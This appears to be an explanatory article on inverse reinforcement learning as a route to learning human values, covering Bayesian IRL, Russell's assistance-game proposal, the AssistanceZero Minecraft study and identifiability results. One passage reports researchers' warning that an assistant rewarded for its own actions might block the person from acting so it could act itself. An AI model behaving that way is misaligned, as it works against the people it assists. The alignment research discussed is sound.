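# Inverse reinforcement learning as a way to learn a full human utility function for AI

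## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what would it mean to learn all human values with it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine learning methods for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a numerical goal and a system learns behaviour that achieves it. IRL starts with a record of behaviour, such as a log of how someone drives, and infers a goal that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell defined the problem in 1998 and later became the most prominent advocate of using IRL to teach AI systems what people value. In the boldest version of that idea, a machine would infer from human behaviour a utility function covering everything people care about, and would then pursue it more effectively than people can.

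### From rewards to behaviour

Both kinds of learning usually start from a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of sequential choice. In Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent observes the state of its surroundings at each step and picks an action. It then receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state.

Maya, for example, has a hot drink at four o'clock every afternoon. The state is whether she is rested or tired that day, and the actions are tea and coffee. Transition probabilities describe how an action changes the next state. In this example, coffee leaves her tired the next day half the time, and tea one time in ten. The reward function scores single steps. Coffee is worth 3 to her, tea is worth 2, and a tired day is worth −5. A discount rate between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, so at a rate of 0.9, tomorrow's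 tiredness counts nine-tenths as much as today's.

A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. To find Maya's best policy, we add up the discounted rewards she can expect from each choice. Looking only one day ahead, the total is 2 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.55 for tea and 3 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75 for coffee, so she should drink tea even though she likes coffee better. With a discount rate of zero, she would ignore tomorrow and drink coffee. Researchers call totals of this kind Q-values. An action's Q-value is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and then follows a given policy, usually the best one.

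"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. This can be awkward for describing what people want. If Maya dislikes having the same drink three days running, a score for a single cup can't express her taste unless the state includes what she drank on the last two days. A utility function avoids this difficulty because it scores whole histories, and *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends IRL to goals that depend on history. For most purposes here, the difference between reward and utility functions is small, and both represent what an agent wants. Both also rest on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the assumption that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number.

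### From behaviour back to rewards

Now suppose an observer sees what Maya drinks each day and knows whether she is rested and what coffee does to her sleep, but does not know the numbers 3, 2 and 5. The inverse problem is to recover these numbers. Ng and Russell (2000) published the first machine-learning methods for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal.

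Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that behaviour rarely singles out one answer. In a four-state example of theirs, an expert keeps returning to a state from which chance may carry it to either of two others, and a high reward in any of the three would explain the habit. They therefore proposed to infer a probability for every candidate reward function R, using Bayes' theorem:

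P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible R was before anyone observed the agent. It might be the same for all reward functions within some range, or higher for those that give most states a reward near zero and a few states a large one, as when someone is heading for a goal. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that an agent pursuing R would have behaved as this one did. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the posterior, the probability the observer should assign to R after seeing the behaviour.

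Bayes' theorem does not supply the likelihood. For that the observer needs a behavioural model, a rule that leads from what people want to what they do, with their errors included. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, on which better options are exponentially more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a choice between two options in a form that fits Maya's case directly:

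P(tea) = exp(β × r(tea)) / [exp(β × r(tea)) + exp(β × r(coffee))]

Here r is the reward of each option, and beta (β) measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, her chance of making a mistake approaches zero.

Suppose for now that Maya cares only about the drink and not about sleep. She picks tea on 80% of afternoons, so the odds of tea over coffee are 4 to 1. Dividing the probability of tea by that of coffee gives exp(β × [r(tea) − r(coffee)]) = 4, so β times the difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only this product. The reward for tea could be higher than that for coffee by 1.39 (if β is 1), 0.139 (if β is 10) or 13.9 (if β is 0.1). Maya would therefore choose tea equally often if she had a slight preference and chose very carefully, or if she had a strong preference but kept picking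 the wrong tin by mistake. Watching her for another ten years would give a more precise estimate of the 80% but would not help distinguish these two cases.

How much this matters depends on whether β is the same for all of Maya's choices. If she is equally reliable in everything she does, the same unknown positive number multiplies all her rewards, which does not change which policy is best. An observer could still learn that she cares ten times as much about one thing as about another. But if she is careful about choosing a house and careless about drinks, comparing how much she cares about each requires knowing how careful she is with each, and her choices alone do not reveal that.

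The Bayesian calculation is simple once β is fixed. Suppose β is 1 and there are two equally likely candidate utility functions, one that values tea 1.39 more than coffee and one that values coffee 1.39 more than tea. Each cup of tea Maya chooses multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by four, and each cup of coffee divides them by four. After ten afternoons with eight teas and two coffees, the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. If the observer had assumed that Maya never errs, the same record would have ruled out both candidates, because she chose each drink at least once.

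For choices with later consequences, Ramachandran and Amir replace the immediate reward with the Q-value. They also assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward rather than exploring, and that its policy does not change over time, so they can multiply the probabilities of the separate actions. In simulations with between 10 and 1,000 states, their method came substantially closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. The experts in those simulations were two imperfect programs, a learner that had not quite reached the best policy and a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The experimenters could check the method's answers against rewards they had written themselves, but no such check is possible for a person, whose true rewards are unknown.

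The Boltzmann distribution remains the default model of people's errors, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still refers to it as standard. Jeon and colleagues give a derivation. If all one knows about a person is how far her choices fall short of the best available reward on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that assumes the least beyond that, and a larger shortfall means a lower β. There is some empirical support too, as *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites studies in which the model predicted human actions well. But successful prediction is weaker support than it looks because, as Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans stress in a post on the pitfalls of IRL, human values are never directly observed, so a model can predict what people do and still be wrong about what they want.

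### What the inferred reward is for

How much that weakness matters depends on what the result is used for. Much of the research aims to copy a skilled performer, a task called apprenticeship learning. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses activities such as driving, where an expert can show what to do but would struggle to state exactly how speed trades off against comfort or safety. The paper assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. Its algorithm searches for the weights, and it comes close to the expert's performance even if it never finds the correct weights.

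A system could also copy the expert's actions without inferring any reward. According to Ramachandran and Amir, the advantage of inferring a reward function is that it describes the task compactly and still applies when the surroundings change. If the road changes, for example, the system can compute a new policy from the old reward. They also showed that when several reward functions remain plausible, the system should average them, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the policy that is best for the average. This minimises the expected loss, provided that the prior and the behavioural model are sound.

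IRL can also help a machine work with or around people in a single task. Arora and Doshi's (2021) survey of the field describes a car joining a motorway. A system could use recorded trajectories of vehicles at entry ramps to learn how a typical driver weighs safety against speed when merging. Jeon and colleagues extend the approach to robots that learn from many kinds of human response besides demonstrations, such as a push on the robot's arm or a choice between two routes. In one of their examples, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two routes to the goal, one over the rug and one around it, the answer gives information only about the rug, not about the goal. In a task this small, the designers can list in advance the few features that might matter and then ask for the comparisons that are missing.

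Unlike the first two uses, the third requires the machine to know what people want in general. Steinhardt and Evans describe it as learning human values and implementing them in artificial agents that are much more powerful than any human and act with much broader scope. Such an agent would act in situations where it had never watched people choose, and it would look for better options than people had found.

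A mistake about why Maya chooses tea may not matter to a machine that only copies her, but it can matter to one that tries to improve on her choices. On the numbers above, she likes coffee better but drinks tea for the sake of her sleep, and tea comes out ahead by 0.8. Now imagine a second Maya who does not mind being tired and values tea at 2.8 and coffee at 2, so that tea is again ahead by 0.8. With the same β, both choose tea equally often, and a machine that copies them serves mostly tea and does equally well by both. A machine that is free to improve on their choices might instead buy decaffeinated coffee, which tastes of coffee and is as harmless to sleep as tea. Decaf is worth 2.55 to the first Maya, more than tea at 1.55, but only 2 to the second, who values tea at 2.8. Offering decaf once would show which set of values Maya has, but there are theorems about cases in which no further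 observation would settle the question.

### Ambitious value learning

Researchers call the third use ambitious value learning. The AI researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, defines it as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The function has to capture what humans care about well enough that a system more capable than people could use it to make the world better for them than they could themselves. Imitation, by contrast, at best matches human performance, and narrow value learning learns only what people want in a limited domain. In *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a Cambridge reading group discussing Shah's series of posts, Garriga Alonso (2019) called this the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety and thought it almost the only way to solve the problem if one pictures AI as pursuing long-term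 goals.

Shah presents ambitious value learning as a proposed solution to what he calls the specification problem, the problem of defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system. The definition must make it possible in theory to compute what the system should do, but it need not be practical. It may require infinite computing power or endless questions to a human. Actually computing the behaviour is a further problem, which Shah equates with AI safety as a whole.

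Shah turns to data because people are unlikely to write down a good specification by thinking hard. Small errors in a stated goal can lead to bad results, and designers have repeatedly seen systems satisfy an objective as written in ways nobody intended. Machine learning, however, is good at picking out one hypothesis from a vast number when given suitable evidence, and human behaviour may be such evidence. Shah also assumes that the AI system maximises the expected value of an explicit utility function, which may depend on history. He mentions the usual justifications for assuming this of advanced AI but does not defend them, and says he is adopting the assumption to see where it leads.

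Shah then assumes as much computing power and data as the proposal could use. The data can include what a person would do if placed in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world and given false memories of the life that led up to it. These assumptions let him set aside several problems that would probably be serious in practice. A real system might act on its estimate of the utility function before the estimate had settled. It might meet circumstances unlike those in its data, where the learned function no longer holds, a problem called distributional shift. The search for a good utility function, or for the best way to satisfy it, might also stop at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. If ambitious value learning fails even without these problems, the fault lies in its definition, and more data or faster computers will not fix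 it. Success under these assumptions would show little about whether anyone could build a safe system.

One commenter on the post doubted that unlimited data of this kind would help. The commenter argued that people given different memories would become different people with different values, so the simulated choices would not yield a consistent utility function for anyone. Shah suggested simulating only what might happen next to the person as they are today, with all their existing memories. But he conceded that if different experiences really do produce different values, any scheme in which an AI maximises expected utility is in trouble, whether or not it learns the utility function from behaviour. Shah thought ambitious value learning was difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for, mainly because a system can do better than people only if it has a good model of their mistakes.

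The question is whether any amount of human behaviour could determine a utility function that a system far more capable than people could safely maximise. If behaviour is not enough, the next questions are what would have to be added and whether anyone could know that the addition was right.

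## What did Stuart Russell propose?

Russell first treated IRL as a scientific problem. In 1998 he noted that nobody can see the reward functions of people and animals directly, but that an observer might infer them from behaviour. He also expected the results to help machines learn tasks from demonstrators. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had the same two purposes. Ng and Russell worked out which reward functions would make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for choosing among them. Two of these require knowing what the agent would do in every state. By the 2010s Russell was writing about the danger of powerful systems with the wrong objective, and he proposed IRL as part of the solution.

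### Why learn the objective from behaviour?

Objectives that people write down leave things out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) argued that a system that controls many variables, but whose objective mentions only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a company tells a scheduling program to minimise delivery times and says nothing about drivers' hours. If a longer shift saves even a minute, the best schedule by that objective has the longest shifts the program can arrange. The company could add a term for drivers' hours, but then it would have to think of everything else it cares about too. In the same essay, Russell called human values "(at best) very difficult to pin down".

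In another essay, for the online magazine Edge, he suggested that machines should learn those values. He complained that AI researchers take the utility function as given, so they can blame the function when a system behaves badly, an excuse he said nobody would accept from a person. He called IRL "one possibility" for doing better. In his example, a household robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. The robot does not come to want coffee itself, but uses what it has learned to help its owner.

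Russell's first reason for optimism was the amount of evidence about human values. Most of what people have written or filmed is about human actions, and much of it also records what other people thought of those actions. He also expected that machines could share what they learned wherever people's values agree, and that companies would have commercial reasons to solve the problem. Finally, he wrote that learning values did not seem "intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works". This is the most doubtful of his reasons, since a machine can observe the weather directly but not people's values.

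Steinhardt and Evans agree that data are plentiful, citing the trillions of data points in Facebook's logs, but they doubt that current techniques can use most of the data. An IRL algorithm needs a sequence of states and actions, and a model of how actions change the state. A film of two pilots in a cockpit supplies neither. The camera may miss a slight movement of the controls, and the film may skip forward in time. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the software must either count the blow as evidence of his values or ignore it, and the footage does not show which is right. Website logs do record states and actions, but only of what people do on a computer. They might show a student reading course notes most evenings, but not the exam or the internship that the reading was for.

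Russell favoured learning a reward function over copying what people do because, as he had long argued, rewards carry over to new situations better than policies. Russell (2017) described the learned function as "a succinct explanation" of the other agent's behaviour. The advantage is greatest when the learner's abilities differ from the demonstrator's. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of drivers in the 1930s, whose actions would be hard to translate into a policy for a self-driving car. But those drivers presumably wanted to arrive quickly and unhurt, as passengers do now.

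### The three principles

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell put the proposal into three principles, which he repeats in an essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The machine has no objective except to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

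In the 2017 slides, Russell wrote "values" where the book has "preferences", and called behaviour the "best" source rather than the "ultimate" one. He explained the first change in a passage of the book that the editor Nathan Gardels reprinted in Noema (*Human-Compatible AI*). In ordinary speech, values are what people consult in a moral dilemma, but Russell meant the economist's notion of utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". The change to "ultimate" may also matter, because it allows a machine to learn from books or conversation, which are themselves products of human behaviour.

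Russell's proposal differs from the usual way of building AI because the machine is uncertain about its objective. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes a "standard model" in which a system optimises a fixed, known objective, and argues that this model will become untenable because objectives are hard to specify "completely and correctly". A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking whether the objective is right. Uncertainty gives it a reason to ask questions and accept correction, and even, Russell argues, to let people switch it off.

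### How much did he think a machine could learn?

Russell wants the machine to learn about everything a person cares about, but he does not expect it to finish. The passage in *Human Compatible* proposes that machines learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", while remaining aware that these predictions are "highly uncertain and incomplete". A ranking of whole lives is about as broad as the utility function in Shah's definition of ambitious value learning. But Shah's definition requires a function good enough to give to a maximiser, and Russell rejects something close to that in the same passage. He calls "putting in values" a mistake because they are so difficult to get exactly right and errors could be catastrophic.

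Russell also doesn't think a machine needs complete knowledge of what people want to be safe. He wants machines to bring him the right pizza and not to destroy the human race by accident. He writes that they could resolve most moral dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe, since the survival of humanity is not a dilemma. On this view, a machine could be safe even if it didn't yet know many of the things people want, as long as it had learned the few things survival depends on and was cautious about the rest.

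The Edge essay goes further towards the ambitious version. In it, Russell imagined giving a machine a very broad prior over human values and making it averse to risk. Before taking any serious action, it would talk with people at length and study their history and literature to find out what they "really, really want". He thought it "ought to be possible" to produce this behaviour, but admitted that nobody yet understood how far a more capable machine would magnify the harm from small errors about values. In a later talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he claimed only that people will be happy with the result "under certain assumptions". He assumes that machines can keep getting closer to what people want and can tell how far they still have to go, but he does not claim in any of these texts that behaviour determines a complete and correct utility function.

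### Irrational, numerous and ill-intentioned people

Russell acknowledged from the start that people make poor demonstrators. In the Edge essay he calls them "inconsistent, irrational, and weak-willed", and he did not think the problem was easy in practice. His answer there was the broad prior and the long conversation. In 2026, he and colleagues considered people who are still learning.

When critics asked whose values he would install, Russell replied that a machine could in principle learn a separate model of each of the billions of people on Earth. He pointed out that Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles. This suggests that storage is no obstacle, but a profile that predicts clicks is far from a model of which life someone would prefer. Russell told Gardels that when people's preferences conflict, someone has to make trade-offs, "whether the choice is made by an AI system,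 the UN", a company or God. He gave the example of a machine that maximises the sum of everyone's utilities. If its action affected only one community, its choice would reflect that community's preferences. However, adding up utilities requires a common scale, and Maya's choices of drink were not even enough to determine how strongly she preferred tea.

Some people also want to harm others. Russell told Gardels that the right to life outweighs, "every time", a religious belief that requires killing someone "for no other good reason", and that this limits the weight such beliefs can have. To apply such a rule, a machine needs information about why people want things as well as what they want. Someone who would pay to see a rival lose a job might be envious, or might know that the rival had been stealing.

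### The assistance game

The three principles have a mathematical form, the assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues published a version in 2014 under the name "hidden-goal MDPs", and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues published theirs in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it as a game between a person H and an assistant R with these parts:

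- a set of states S, and a rule for how the players' actions change the state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, where each θ stands for one thing the person might want;
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which both players receive, and a discount rate γ;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ.

Only the person knows θ. Her policy can depend on it, while the assistant's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions so far. Both aim to make the same quantity as large as possible:

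J = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

This is the expected discounted sum of their shared reward. If we hold the person's policy fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the hidden part is what the person wants.

In standard IRL, the person does the task as if no one were watching, and the machine infers her reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this is not always the best way to teach. The two Mayas from earlier both choose tea over coffee by a margin of 0.8, but the first likes coffee better and is protecting her sleep, while the second likes tea. In this example, an assistant thinks each Maya is equally likely. Maya makes herself a tea or a coffee today, and the assistant will serve her either tea or decaf for the next ten days. If she thinks only of today's cup, she makes tea in both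 cases and the assistant learns nothing. It then serves decaf, which is worth an average of 2.275 a day across the two Mayas, against 2.175 for tea, and the second Maya loses 0.8 a day.

Suppose the first Maya drinks a coffee today as a signal, and the assistant knows to read it as one. She gives up 0.8 once. The assistant can then serve each Maya what she prefers, which spares the second Maya a loss of 8 over the ten days, ignoring further discounting. The best joint plan therefore includes a cup that an ordinary IRL algorithm would treat as a mistake. The plan also depends on both sides understanding that the coffee is a signal. An assistant that used the Boltzmann model would learn nothing from it, because both Mayas are equally likely to choose coffee by accident.

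### An assistant that builds houses

Early demonstrations of the approach were small. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported on self-driving cars that had started backing up slightly at four-way stops to signal human drivers to go first. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, earlier assistance games had about ten or fewer possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Their own game, which Russell also worked on, has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. It takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The person sees the plan of a house, but the assistant does not. Placing or removing a block correctly earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

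The team first used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the assistant with a simulated person. The assistant barely helped. Most of its early guesses about the house were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. When the team rewarded it only for blocks it placed itself and added another training signal, it built about 7% of the house. The researchers warned that this change could be dangerous, since such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

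AssistanceZero works better because it separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero's simulations require a known result for every move, but here the result depends on what the person does next, and the score depends on a plan hidden from the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the plan. For every position in the grid, the network gives a probability for each type of block that might belong there. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's block actions from 200 to 158. Together they completed more of the house than the simulated person did alone.

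A simulated person is useful only if it behaves like real people, so the team compared eight candidate models. One that approximated Boltzmann rationality predicted real players' actions poorly and completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while people completed 25% in the same time. Models that imitated recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The team chose a model that combined imitation with planning and came close to people on both measures. The Boltzmann model's poor results are a reason for caution about using it, because it did badly even in a building task with a clear goal.

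In the final study, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with the expert himself, in random order. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they gave AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others that were wrong for the same reason.

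The study did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings and which Laidlaw and colleagues hope to replace. That method would have required people to judge single actions, and more than half of an assistant's actions are just movements. The assistant also had much help that a learner of human values would lack. It trained on houses from the same collection as the test houses, and its designers had told it that every goal was an arrangement of blocks.

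### How hard are assistance games in general?

AssistanceZero comes with no guarantee for other games. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell also co-authored, studies what an efficient algorithm can guarantee in every game of the following kind. A person and an assistant play for T rounds. In each round the person has some preference θ and acts, the assistant responds to the action without seeing θ, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The benchmark is the fixed pair of policies that would have done best in hindsight.

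Finding that pair by trying them all is feasible only in tiny games. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this search by using submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. We can think of the assistant's policy as a list of responses, one for each action the person might take. Adding a response helps less when the list already has others that serve the same preferences well, and efficient methods exist for problems with this structure.

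Their algorithms guarantee a total reward that approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark. Over T rounds, the shortfall grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors and constants, it averages 0.1 per round after 10,000 rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to policies for the assistant, the shortfall grows only as the square root of T, which would average 0.01 per round over the same period. The person also has to follow an algorithm, changing her policy rarely so that the assistant, which has to adapt quickly, can keep up.

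Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than this 63% in every such game unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists believe is false. Particular games may be much easier. For learning human values, though, the assumptions matter more than the percentage. The assistant sees its reward after every round, but a machine that only watched Maya would never see one. The preferences may change from round to round, but their sequence must not depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist if it can, and a powerful assistant might well change what people want.

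### People who act so as to reveal their goals

The first Maya's cup of coffee was an example of what researchers call pedagogic behaviour, an action chosen partly to inform the machine. A machine that interprets actions this way is called "pragmatic". *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how much this can achieve in a game with blocks. A person and a robot have stacked one block on another, and each has one block left to place. One possible goal needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

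A person who wants both blocks at the side will place hers there, but someone with the other goal might do the same, since she could start with either block. If the robot initially gives the both-at-the-side goal probability b, standard IRL raises it to at most 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes the person to be. If b is 1/4, the probability rises to at most 0.4, so the robot puts its block on top and spoils the structure. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can do nothing to get the shape she wants, and the authors call the robot "incorrigible" in the short term.

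The person can avoid this problem by anticipating how a standard IRL robot would respond, provided the real robot expects her to do so. Someone who wants a block on top then places it there herself, because that makes her goal obvious. A block at the side is now evidence for the other goal, and the robot's probability for that goal approaches 1 as the person's assumed rationality grows without limit. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by signalling. Maya lost 0.8 with her coffee, so the proof does not cover her game.

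Earlier researchers had objected that a pragmatic robot depends more heavily on the assumption that people are trying to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, even if the assumption is inaccurate, such a robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. But their own reward table shows how a misunderstanding could produce the wrong shape. A person who wants one block on top and one at the side, and who doesn't know the convention, will start at the side half the time. The pragmatic robot then adds a second block at the side, whereas a standard IRL robot that began with a low b would have completed the shape she wanted. The paper reports no trials with human participants, so it is not known how often people would choose the move that signals their goal.

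## Would perfectly rational behaviour reveal a utility function?

Suppose Maya knows exactly what each drink does to her sleep and always takes the option with the highest Q-value. Suppose also that an observer knows this and has seen what she does in every state. Her behaviour in a single environment would still not be enough for the observer to work out what she wants. Much of the remaining ambiguity makes no difference while her surroundings stay the same, but it can matter a great deal once a machine changes what her actions lead to.

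### Why a reward of zero explains any behaviour

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives the exact condition under which a reward function fits the behaviour of a perfect agent. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that depend only on the state:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

Here R lists the reward of each state. P_π contains the transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy π, and P_a contains those for taking action a in every state. (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the policy leads to next states that are on average at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

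A similar inequality describes Maya if we again look only one day ahead. Let c and t be the values of coffee and tea to her, and let d be how bad a tired day is for her. On the earlier figures, the extra tiredness from coffee makes her worse off by 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × d, so tea is a best choice whenever c − t ≤ 0.36d. Both earlier versions of Maya satisfy this, as does one for whom c, t and d are all zero. If she cares about nothing, every policy is equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

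Further observation cannot rule out that a person's reward is constant, meaning she is indifferent to everything, because indifference is consistent with any behaviour in any environment. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent people would sometimes misclassify people who do have preferences, because the two can behave identically. Amin and Singh therefore don't require an algorithm to identify constant rewards. This exception matters little, because a person who is indifferent to everything is no worse off if a machine misunderstands her.

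Ruling out zero still leaves every other combination of c, t and d that satisfies the inequality. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states. This rule produces a single answer, but Amin and Singh call it a heuristic, and we can't tell from Maya's behaviour whether her true rewards have these properties.

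### Watching the same person in other environments

Amin and Singh distinguish representational ambiguity, which nobody could remove, from the ambiguity that comes from watching someone in too few environments. The first kind covers the common multiplier already mentioned and a constant added to every reward, which also leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that if rewards depend only on the state, two reward functions that produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment can differ only in these two ways. A machine acting for one person would do the same things whichever of the two it maximised.

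The other kind, experimental ambiguity, arises when the observed environment doesn't distinguish between two explanations but another could. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can settle this. If the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the observer learns that y has value and something about how much.

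In the most favourable case studied, the experimenter can decide what every action does. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state or move to the other. The state it chooses goes on to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until only the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens at a 70% chance of the best state, that state's reward is 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

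The number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is now the number of states and ε the largest acceptable error. For 1,000 states and an error of at most 0.01, about 27 environments are enough, with ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to narrow down the odds. However, the experimenter has to know what the agent would do in every state of each environment, which could mean 1,000 choices per environment.

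Amin and Singh themselves think it unrealistic that anyone could control an agent's environment so completely, but Shah's idealised version of ambitious value learning allows it by using simulated worlds. So if a person never errs and has the same rewards in every world, experimental ambiguity is an obstacle only in practice. Assuming the same rewards in every world is a strong condition, given the objection that people with different memories might have different values.

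Amin and Singh also tested a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. When the experimenter watched the agent in a single maze, even the best combination of maze and method that they tried typically left the estimate for at least one square off by more than 5. With several mazes, the experimenter can choose each new one to maximise the number of remaining reward functions it is guaranteed to eliminate. They prove that this simple strategy can eliminate almost as many reward functions as the best possible strategy, with only a logarithmic factor more mazes.

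### Potential shaping

If rewards can depend on the action and the next state as well as the current state, there are other ways to change a reward function without changing behaviour. The best known is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state and defines a new reward function:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This works like a loan at the person's own rate of interest. Suppose the discount rate γ is 0.9, one state has a potential of 100 and all the others have a potential of zero. Entering that state adds 90 to her reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 100. When she enters, the later loss is discounted to 90, which cancels the gain, so she has the same reason to enter as before.

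Over a whole history, the gains and costs cancel in the same way, except for the potential of the first state:

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

No policy can change where the person starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one remains the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) credits Ng and colleagues (1999) with the proof, which holds for any transition probabilities.

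It does not hold if the discount rate changes. A machine that discounts the next step at 0.99 counts the repayment of 100 as 99, so a loan that made no difference to the person becomes a loss of 9 for the machine. With a potential of 100,000, the loss would be 9,000, which could outweigh everything else in the reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the discount rate removes any guarantee that the inferred rewards lead to the right policy, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. This is a problem for any plan to infer rewards from impatient people and give those rewards to a machine that looks further ahead.

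### What the standard behavioural models leave open

Skalse and Abate describe a second change that behaviour cannot reveal, which they call S′-redistribution. When an action has several possible outcomes, raising the reward for one and lowering it for another does not affect a person's choices, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. The reward for an outcome that never happens can be any number.

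They then work out exactly which reward functions produce the same behaviour under each of three behavioural models. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known β, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if potential shaping and redistribution turn one into the other. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy model, in which a person values randomness in her choices as well as reward. Under either model, reward functions that produce the same behaviour also rank all policies in the same order in the environment where the observer watched the person. A machine that stays in that environment and discounts at the same rate can use any of them, provided that the behavioural model is correct.

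An observer can learn from perfectly rational behaviour which policies are best but, except in trivial cases, not how the others rank. Even to find all the best policies, the observer has to see every action the person considers best, not just the one she chooses when several are tied. If Maya is perfectly rational, she drinks tea every day whether its utility is higher by 0.8 or by 8. If she makes Boltzmann-type errors instead, an observer can infer the size of the difference from her mistakes, but only if they know her β.

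### When the odds change

Suppose a person can choose between a safe option worth 1 and a gamble with even odds. Under her true reward function, winning the gamble is worth 10 and losing it is worth −10. Under a second reward function, both outcomes of the gamble are worth 0. The gamble has an expected value of 0 under both functions, so she takes the safe option, and we can't tell from her choice which function is hers. If she were Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she would gamble about 27% of the time under either function, so we couldn't tell from her error rate either.

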